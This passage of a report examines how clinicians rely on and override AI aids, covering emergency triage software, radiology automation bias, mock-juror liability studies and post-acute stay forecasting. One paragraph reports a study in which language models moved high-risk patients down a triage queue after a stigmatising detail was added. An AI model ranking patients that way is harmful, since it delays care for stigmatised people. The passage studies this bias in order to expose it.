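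The patient who was refused is also less likely than a manager who bought the program to be satisfied with the explanation "The program ranked her first." In Formosa and colleagues' scenarios, people thought an AI was least appropriate as a decision-maker when it turned them down. A nurse who expects to explain the decision to that patient would need a reason drawn from the charts.

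## Emergency department triage with a software recommendation

In an emergency department, a triage nurse usually decides who is seen first. The nurse has a few minutes to assign an urgency level based on vital signs and whatever the patient can say about what is wrong. That level largely determines how long the patient waits. The most common scale in the United States, the Emergency Severity Index, runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. According to ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 within minutes, while patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a separate area for quick treatment. Between 50 and 70 per cent of patients are assigned level 3, where waits are long.

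Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals and judged that nurses had assigned the wrong triage level in about a third of them. *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* reports that 28.9 per cent of levels were too urgent and 3.3 per cent were not urgent enough. The second figure is small only because few patients are in danger. Of the patients who turned out to need life-stabilising treatment, nurses had put just 66 per cent in level 1 or 2.

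### How the software suggests a level

R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues tested a decision aid for triage in three emergency departments in the northeastern United States, and published the results in NEJM AI in 2025. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. The software takes in the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems and means of arrival. From these it estimates three probabilities:

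- that the patient will die in hospital or go to intensive care,
- that the patient will need emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge them, and
- that the hospital will admit the patient.

It makes these estimates with a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients using a series of simple questions. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short written explanation. The nurse records whether they agree and then assigns a level, which can differ from the software's.

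Setting the thresholds is partly a value judgment, because a lower threshold catches more patients who will deteriorate but also moves forward more people who don't need it. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) modelled this trade-off in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. Under their assumptions, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. That is roughly three or four more false alarms for each extra patient caught, if the low estimates are paired with each other and the high estimates likewise.

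Triage software is good at ranking patients by risk. Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of adults and found that the software ranked a patient who became critically ill above one who did not about 87 per cent of the time. They caution that this does not show that the software leads to better decisions at any particular threshold, or to better outcomes for patients.

### Three departments before and after

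Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before each department adopted the software with the 180 days after. The departments adopted it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The table uses counts from Levin and colleagues, with the top row calculated by subtraction.

| Urgency level | Visits before | Visits after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
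| 4–5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The number of patients in the most urgent levels hardly changed. The large shift was from level 3 to the less urgent levels, where an aid could most easily shorten waits because those patients can use the fast-track area. The median visit fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the software after adjusting for other factors. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news account that quotes the paper at length, reports that the sickest patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. Nurses also became better at identifying on arrival which patients would later need critical care.

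The study was not randomized, so seasonal patterns or other changes in the departments could explain some of these results. Taylor and colleagues also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department. This matters most for the extra patients in levels 4 and 5, because a shorter visit is an improvement only if the nurse was right that they were not very ill.

The hospitals had a financial reason to like the result. Levin (who works for the diagnostics company Danaher) and colleagues calculate that revenue rose by $15.4 million as the departments saw more patients, and that $12.6 million of this was extra margin by hospital accounting. Nurses who know this could reasonably guess which triage levels their managers prefer.

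Few other field studies are available for comparison. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included only six studies of clinical impact. The review by Strong and colleagues included 20 studies of screening and triage. Seventeen had favourable results and none had unfavourable ones, but researchers in this area tended to measure speed and workflow.

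### Nurses who agreed and nurses who did not

Taylor and colleagues compared nurses who usually agreed with the software to nurses who often did not. The high-agreement group generally outperformed the software alone, and the low-agreement group always did worse than it.

A nurse who accepts the suggested level gets the same result as the software, so any difference between them on the same patients must come from overrides. Overrides by nurses who rarely disagreed with the software therefore improved the results on balance, while overrides by nurses who frequently disagreed made them worse.

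Taylor and colleagues point out that the nurses who agreed with the software most often may have been better clinicians, who could tell when it was right. A manager who set a target for agreement would not give the other nurses that skill, and could stop the best ones from making their few useful corrections.

Human judgement does not always improve a model's predictions. The medical reference service epocrates summarises a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues in which nurses predicted at triage whether patients would be admitted. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6 per cent of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4 per cent. Combining the two did no better than the model alone. Predicting admission is different from judging urgency, though, and a nurse who does not improve accuracy on average could still catch a few dangerous mistakes.

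### Overrides in hospital records

There are larger records of overrides for older triage software, which applies a scale's written rules. Physician's Weekly reports on a hospital that used an electronic version of the Canadian triage scale. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma*, studied injured children in six Taiwanese emergency departments. The field study *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (2026) covers a telephone line where nurses use software to advise callers and can consult an emergency physician.

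| Setting | Who could depart from the software | Cases | Share changed | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian scale, adults | Triage nurses | 229,744 | 8.5% | More urgent |
| Taiwan, injured children | Triage nurses | 45,364 | 2.5% | Less urgent (96% of changes) |
| Telephone line | Emergency physicians | 15,196 | 44.0% | Less urgent (77% of changes) |

The telephone figure covers only calls that reached a physician, so it is not a typical override rate. The software had recommended immediate care for 73 per cent of those callers, so physicians had many chances to lower the urgency.

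In Taiwan, nurses changed the software's level for 1,144 children, 78 per cent of whom were between three months and three years old. Their median heart rate was 150, against 101 for the other children. Small children's hearts beat fast, and faster still when they are frightened or in pain, so a rule that treats a fast pulse as a danger sign will often overrate their urgency. The nurses seem to have been correcting this known weakness in the rules, which is a good example of trust with functional specificity. They accepted the software's level for 97.5 per cent of children and mostly overrode it where it was least reliable.

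Both sets of nurses appear to have sorted patients better than the software. At the hospital that used the Canadian scale, nurses changed the level of some patients. Among these patients, those the nurses put in levels 4 and 5 had fewer admissions, intensive-care consultations and deaths than those the software had put there. In Taiwan, 2.6 per cent of the children with a changed level were admitted to hospital or died in the department, compared with 5.5 per cent of the other children. A statistical model predicted hospital admission slightly better from the nurses' final levels than from the software's.

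These comparisons cover only the overrides that nurses made. They do not identify the cases in which nurses should have overridden the software but did not, which are among the 91.5 and 97.5 per cent where its level stood. The nurses also did not record their own level before seeing the software's, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance cannot be calculated from these records.

### The outcome nobody observes

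A more basic problem with judging overrides by outcomes is that each patient gets only one triage level, and that level changes their care. If a nurse moves someone forward and prompt treatment prevents a collapse, the record shows a patient who turned out fine, just as it would if the move had been unnecessary.

Suppose nurses move 100 patients from the software's level 3 up to level 2. If these patients had waited longer, 20 would have needed intensive care, but prompt treatment prevents this for 8 of them. Nurses also move 100 other patients down from level 2 to level 3. Five of these would have needed intensive care even with prompt treatment, and the longer wait adds 3 more.

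| Override | Intensive care at the software's level (never observed) | Intensive care at the nurse's level | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients moved up | 20 | 12 | 8 fewer |
| 100 patients moved down | 5 | 8 | 3 more |

A reviewer who has only the third column might count an upward override as right if the patient later needed intensive care, and a downward override as right if the patient did not. By that test, 12 of the upward overrides and 92 of the downward ones were right. Yet the upward overrides helped these patients, while the downward ones harmed them. This comparison still omits the effect on other patients in the queue, since moving one patient forward makes someone else wait.

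The error can also make the nurse's judgment look better than it was. A doctor who sees "level 2" on a chart may order more tests and admit the patient more readily, so the level itself can contribute to the admission that seems to justify it. In Taiwan, physicians treated children on the basis of the nurses' final levels, so some of the apparent improvement in prediction could have arisen this way. Deaths are less affected by this problem, but only 79 of the 45,364 children died in hospital, which is too few to evaluate the 1,144 overrides.

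Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs an injection within minutes but may go home the same day. Machine-learning software trained to judge urgency from admissions and intensive-care stays could rate such patients as low-risk, because the nurses who treated past patients recognised the danger and dealt with it. A nurse who overrode that rating would be right, but a later check against admissions would count the override as a mistake.

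A hospital could display recommendations only on randomly chosen shifts, then compare deaths and later admissions with those from the other shifts. This would measure the software's overall effect on patients, but not whether a particular override was right. To test that, the hospital would have to randomly assign patients either the nurse's or the software's triage level when the two disagree, which would be hard to defend unless both levels were clearly safe.

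### Crowding and the order of judgement

An override matters more when the department is busy. When a doctor is free, a patient at level 3 may wait no longer than one at level 2, but on a crowded evening they can wait hours longer. Crowding also worsens the nurse's judgement. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage*, a Korean study, cites research in which overcrowding increased triage errors, especially among the most serious cases.

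That study does not address whether crowding also makes nurses follow software more, and the question seems open. A reasonable guess is that it does, because accepting a suggested level is the quickest way to finish a triage and people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention.

Hospitals can also choose when the nurse sees the advice. In the departments Taylor and colleagues studied, the recommendation appeared before the nurse assigned a level, so it could shape the nurse's view from the start. KATE, Mednition's triage tool, instead alerts the nurse when its level differs from the one the nurse has chosen, according to the Worcester Business Journal. It can also catch data-entry errors, such as a breathing rate of 18 entered as the heart rate.

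Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested a similar order in an online experiment, reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026). Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right for 92.5 per cent of pairs. Some saw the AI's answer alongside the photographs. Others answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Those who answered first were less likely to follow the AI. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

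If nurses behave similarly, KATE's order will protect their independent judgement, but they will ignore some warnings. Another drawback, which the experiment did not measure, is that no alert appears when the nurse and the software make the same mistake. A nurse used to alerts may take the absence of one as confirmation.

A hospital could instead withhold advice that is likely to be bad. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* describes a second model that identifies doubtful predictions and hides them from the person deciding. The human decision-makers in the study were simulated, so real nurses might respond differently when a prediction is missing.

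### Who reviews the decision

Nurses at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts worried about liability when the hospital introduced KATE in 2023. Managers worked with the nurses' union to assure nurses that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*. The Taiwanese hospitals required nurses to record a reason for each override, and physicians could see the original level in the notes. Accepting the software's level required no explanation. This difference may have discouraged overrides, but its effect is unknown because every nurse in the study worked under the same rule.

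Reviewers also need a standard for the correct triage level, and their standards differ widely. In *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a Brazilian study, the treating physician entered a new level at the end of each visit, knowing the outcome. By that standard, nurses had assigned the wrong level in 17 per cent of 96,071 visits. Inspira Health, which adopted KATE in 2024, had put its own rate of undertriage at 23.2 per cent of all visits, according to *AI and triage redesign* in Becker's Hospital Review. That is seven times the rate that Sax and colleagues found, and such a large difference probably reflects how undertriage was defined more than how well the nurses performed.

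Ken Shanahan, a senior nursing director at UMass Memorial, told TechTarget that nurses' triage accuracy there rose from about 55 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent with the software. If a hospital judges accuracy by a standard that resembles the software's own method, some of such a rise may only reflect nurses agreeing with the software more often.

No triage study appears to have tested whether feedback or review changes how nurses rely on software. The nearest thing is Shanahan's anecdote from the first weeks with KATE, when a nurse disagreed with the tool's assessment of how ill a patient was, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. The nurse concluded that KATE had picked up something a human had missed, and Shanahan described the staff as "definitely sold at that point."

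One seizure is a poor basis for trusting a tool in general, but nurses are most likely to get this kind of feedback because a patient who collapses in the waiting room is hard to miss. When the software overestimates a patient's risk and the nurse accepts its recommendation, the patient is seen early and goes home, and nobody learns that the patient could have waited. If nurses learn only from visible incidents, they could gradually come to accept every warning. A fairer review would sample accepted recommendations as well as overrides and send the findings to the nurse who made each decision.

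### Language models

Newer triage tools use large language models, which can read a nurse's free-text notes. Much of the 2026 research tests them on old records or invented cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several models retrospectively on 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) used invented conversations. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), a retrospective study in Hong Kong, evaluated a model that looked up guidelines and real past cases before assigning a triage level.

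Performance varies a great deal between models. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o chose the same triage level as a physician for 76.1 per cent of children, compared with 53.1 per cent for nurses and 47.0 per cent for Grok 3. Both models are now old. More importantly for oversight, these comparisons test models against nurses, so they do not show what a nurse would do with a model's answer while a patient waits.

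*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study by researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center. They used real emergency records to pair patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked AI models which patient should go first, then changed a single detail in the record and asked again. Across 221,556 tests, adding one stigmatising detail moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue.

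Because only that detail changed, the researchers could attribute the new ranking to it, which is much harder to do with ordinary hospital records. A human check may offer limited protection against this bias, because a nurse reads the same label in the same record and may share the prejudice. A nurse who shares it would accept the lower level, and the hospital's override data would show an agreement.

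## Radiologists, the patient record and the jury

Radiologists diagnose individual patients rather than allocating care among them, but the best evidence on how clinicians expect to be judged by those who may later judge them, and on how those people actually judge them, comes from radiology. Radiologists also have good reason to think about missed findings. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3 per cent of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6 per cent in other specialties.

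### How strongly wrong advice pulls

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

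| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. However, the table compares different mammograms rather than the same ones with and without advice. Some of the 12 may have been harder to classify anyway, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how many errors the advice caused.

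*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing comparison, with nine readers assessing 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience may therefore protect against automation bias better on some tasks than on others, though the groups in both experiments were very small.

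Readers can also make omission errors, missing something because the AI did not mark it, like the students who stopped scanning their gauges. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 per cent working alone and 39 per cent with the AI.

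Training does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. In the randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three cases. The group that received the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

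Doctors can also gain too little from good advice. Sánchez describes another trial, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why access to the model helped so little. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions.

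Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias, though his experiment did not test this. Whether it works for radiologists probably depends on which decisions they expect to have to defend.

### Keeping the AI's result on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested one source of that expectation. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they received results that they believed came from AI programs but that the researchers had chosen. Of the 90 results,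 78 were right, eight labelled a healthy patient's X-ray abnormal and four labelled a cancer patient's X-ray normal.

The AI's results were identical in all three sessions, but the experimenter said in one session that they would not be saved and in the other two that they would be kept in the patient's file. In one of the two sessions with saved results, the radiologists also saw a box around any area the AI had supposedly found suspicious.

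A lasting record is a form of accountability because someone can ask about a disagreement later. If a patient sues, the patient's lawyer can find that the AI flagged the X-ray as abnormal and ask why the radiologist did not, unless the hospital has deleted the result. But the record does not show how carefully the radiologist looked, so the lawyer is more likely to ask about the disagreement than about the reasoning. This does not fully meet the conditions under which accountability tends to produce careful thought, because the radiologist can guess which answer will be easiest to defend.

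The table gives error rates for the 12 X-rays on which the AI's result was wrong.

| Session | Missed cancers when the AI said "normal" | Unneeded follow-ups when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists ordered more unnecessary follow-ups when they expected the AI's result to stay in the patient's file than when they expected it to be deleted (p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers when they expected it to stay, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues assume that when the AI's result is on record, agreeing with it is legally safer than disagreeing.

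Wrong results raised the rate of unneeded follow-ups by 29 percentage points even when the radiologists expected the results to be deleted, and keeping them in the record added only 5.5 points more. Even without a record, the radiologists had an audience, because the experimenter listened to every session by video and had told them that he and a senior colleague would compare their performance.

The evidence that the record has an effect is also thin. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one of the six radiologists, who had guessed that the experiment might be about his or her behaviour. In each session, the remaining five made a total of 40 decisions on the eight X-rays that the AI wrongly called abnormal, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two decisions. All six radiologists co-wrote the article, though they learned of the deception only after the experiment. Bernstein and colleagues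 think the effect would be larger in practice, where mistakes have real legal consequences, but this has not been tested.

The comparison also covers only wrong AI results, so it does not show whether deleting results improves calibration or only makes radiologists more sceptical. The box looks more promising, because with it radiologists missed fewer cancers when the AI was wrong and caught more when it was right. But the session with the box always came last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

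### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

Radiologists' fear of leaving a disagreement on file is justified only if juries care about it. Few lawsuits over medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. The analysis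 covers the 1,356 participants left after exclusions, mostly for failing comprehension questions.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Including physicians is important because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The table groups the average ratings from both experiments by the dose the patient received.

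| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, but its other figures imply 6.07.)

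Comparing rows with the same dose shows how much the AI's support helped the doctor. In 2020, it made a difference of 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave. The treatment and the harm were the same in each comparison, so American adults were giving doctors credit for following advice that had turned out badly.

In 2023 the AI's support raised American adults' ratings by only 0.42 points. The pattern of judgments was the same as before, as Tacconelli and colleagues stress, but the effect was only about a third as large. A change in attitudes to AI or the new wording of the question may explain the difference. Among German physicians, the AI's support raised ratings by 0.76 points for the nonstandard dose and by a non-significant 0.24 points for the standard one.

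Rejecting the AI's advice did not count against the doctor when the AI recommended the nonstandard dose. All three groups in the later experiment rated accepting and rejecting that advice about equally. A doctor who rejects such advice loses the AI's support but can cite standard practice as a defence, which roughly offsets the loss. Doctors face the most pressure to comply when the AI recommends what most of them would do anyway.

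Bernstein and several co-authors tested a missed diagnosis in a study published in NEJM AI in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the size of its two groups as 652 and 682 people. Each group read about a radiologist who was being sued, in one case for missing a brain bleed and in the other for missing cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports how often participants sided with the patient in the case of the brain bleed:

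| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of scans the AI labels normal that are in fact abnormal. Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as infallible, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to radiologists. Participants may also have reasoned that if the AI rarely misses a bleed, one it did miss must have been hard to see.

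The share of people who blamed the radiologist was nearly 19 percentage points higher when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI than when no AI was used. It was only about six points lower when the radiologist agreed with a wrong AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 130 people in each condition. The evidence that disagreeing with a correct AI increases blame is therefore stronger than the evidence that agreeing with a wrong one reduces it.

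### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In a 2026 follow-up in Nature Health, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein and colleagues asked whether radiologists could protect themselves by working in a different order. The study had 282 people read about the same brain bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist found no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

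When the radiologist did one reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) when the radiologist did two. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to that for a radiologist who used no AI.

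The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so participants were responding to the radiologist's method. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of reading the scan twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Participants might have given just as much credit to a radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the AI's flag. The experiment also does not show that two readings prevent mistakes, so a hospital that adopted this procedure could reduce its legal risk and still miss as many bleeds.

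Observers may misjudge a person's contribution even without a lawsuit or an injured patient. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied pairs in which one person made decisions with help from an automated system and the other watched. Both broadly agreed on how capable the person and the system were. But observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when judging how responsible the person was for the outcome. The people making the decisions tended to attribute bad outcomes more to the system than to their own limitations.

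Douer and Meyer warn that managers may blame people for bad outcomes even when those people were right to trust a system. If a program is right 95 times out of 100 and a nurse cannot recognise the other five, following it every time may be the best the nurse can do. A manager who reviews one of those five cases may still blame the nurse for missing the mistake.

### When fear of blame favours compliance

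A doctor can follow or override the AI, and the AI can be right or wrong. The table uses the brain bleed case to show what the doctor may have to answer for in each combination.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor follows** | Correct diagnosis, with little to explain | Missed bleed that the AI also missed: 50% of mock jurors side with the patient |
| **Doctor overrides** | Missed bleed that the AI found: nearly 75% side with the patient | Correct diagnosis, but the doctor may get no credit because no harm occurred |

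A simplified example shows when these incentives could lead to worse care. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments, and either would do the patient equal harm if it were the wrong one. The AI recommends one of them, but the doctor thinks the recommendation has only a 45 per cent chance of being right. Suppose also that every injured patient sues, and that juries find against 50 per cent of doctors who followed wrong advice and 75 per cent of those who overrode right advice.

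- If the doctor follows the AI, the chance of harming the patient is 55 per cent, and the chance of losing a lawsuit is 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5 per cent.
- If the doctor overrides it, the chance of harm is 45 per cent, and the chance of losing a lawsuit is 0.45 × 0.75 = 33.75 per cent.

Overriding is better for the patient but riskier for the doctor. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, overriding it reduces the doctor's legal risk only when

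0.75*p* < 0.50(1 − *p*), or *p* < 0.40.

Overriding the AI is better for the patient whenever *p* is below 0.50. Fear of blame therefore favours the worse choice only when *p* is between 0.40 and 0.50. Below 0.40, when the doctor is more confident that the AI is wrong, following it is worse for both doctor and patient because an injury becomes much more likely. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer similarly advises doctors to reject advice they strongly believe is wrong, since doing so could prevent harm.

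If forming an opinion first reduced the 75 per cent to 53 per cent, as in the experiment with two readings, the threshold would rise from 0.40 to about 0.49. That would remove nearly all the conflict between the doctor's interests and the patient's.

Reading scans differs from this example because one mistake carries more legal risk than the other. If the radiologist wrongly agrees with an AI flag, the patient has an unnecessary test, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. A radiologist who fears blame therefore has reason to accept almost every flag. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the juror studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this caution leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients.

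But if the AI calls the scan normal, the same fear gives radiologists a reason to order another test, which means overriding the AI. A radiologist who is cautious about liability therefore has reason to follow the AI only when it has flagged something. In the experiment with chest X-rays, keeping the AI's result in the file significantly affected only unneeded follow-ups, which fits this explanation. But the radiologists also seemed to miss more cancers when the file would keep a wrong "normal" result, although caution should have led them to miss fewer. This could have been chance, since each session included only 20 such decisions.

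A charge nurse's bed decision is closer to the example with two treatments, because giving the bed to the wrong patient can harm the other one, however the program ranked them. Such decisions may be less likely to reach a jury, since it is hard to prove that a patient would have done better in intensive care. The nurse might then worry more about a manager, who may have their own reasons to prefer that the nurse agree with the software.

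### What physicians expect

Not all physicians expect to be legally safer if they agree with the AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians and showed them a mock-up of a program that recommends drug doses. Most said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with their own decision, because following it might expose them to additional liability. One said of prescribing a drug, "it's still 100% on me." Fear of blame would lead these physicians to rely on the AI too little.

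All ten nevertheless worried that physicians would rely on the AI without thinking critically, and one described how tempting this would be on a busy day. The difference may come from when they imagined seeing the advice. Nine of the ten said they would start with the patient's information and use the AI as a final check, when they would already have their own decision to defend. Under time pressure, they might look at the recommendation first. They might also be wrong about the law. Mansi and Riedl cite research in which physicians changed how they practised to reduce their legal risk without accurately understanding it.

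Physicians interviewed about AI in psychiatry for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One psychiatrist asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

One of Mansi and Riedl's physicians feared that a lawyer could use a record that they had rejected the AI's advice to question how well they knew the guidelines. Deleting the AI's result would remove this risk, but it would also prevent the hospital from learning how often its staff had been right to disagree.

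A fuller record might work better. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and says that "the system produced it" should not count as a reason. Clinicians would therefore have to explain agreement as well, whereas the Taiwanese hospitals asked nurses to explain only their overrides. If the record also included the opinion the clinician held before seeing the AI's result, a reviewer could check whether the advice had changed it.

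## Predicted length of stay and the pressure to comply in post-acute care

Staff who review nursing-home stays for a health insurer answer to an employer that can measure their decisions all year, whereas the scrutiny radiologists fear comes only if something goes wrong. Journalists reported that managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, pressed staff to keep the length of patients' stays close to a computer's forecast. The evidence comes from internal documents, employees, court filings and a Senate investigation. It is weaker than an experiment at establishing cause, but it concerns real patients and jobs.

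### Care after a hospital stay

Post-acute care helps people recover after they leave hospital. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes three kinds of facility. Skilled nursing facilities offer short-term nursing and therapy, inpatient rehabilitation facilities offer more intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat people who remain critically ill for a long time. Other patients receive care at home.

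Most of the patients are older people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme. By 2023 more than half of those eligible, over 30 million people, had chosen Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer runs the plan. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so a shorter stay in a nursing facility saves the insurer money. The insurer must still cover whatever traditional Medicare would. The main test for covering a stay in a skilled nursing facility is whether the patient currently needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. The test does not depend on how long similar patients stayed.

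### What nH Predict forecasts

NaviHealth has managed post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, since July 2019. Its forecasting tool, nH Predict, compares each new patient with about six million others in its database, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Staff reportedly enter details such as the patient's age, living situation and physical abilities.

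UnitedHealth Group lists the tool's outputs in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn declarations filed with it. The outputs include an estimated length of stay, the intensity of therapy, the progress the patient may make, the help they will need afterwards and their risk of returning to hospital. These forecasts are useful for planning a patient's discharge. If the patient will probably go home in two weeks, staff can start arranging home care and ordering safety equipment now.

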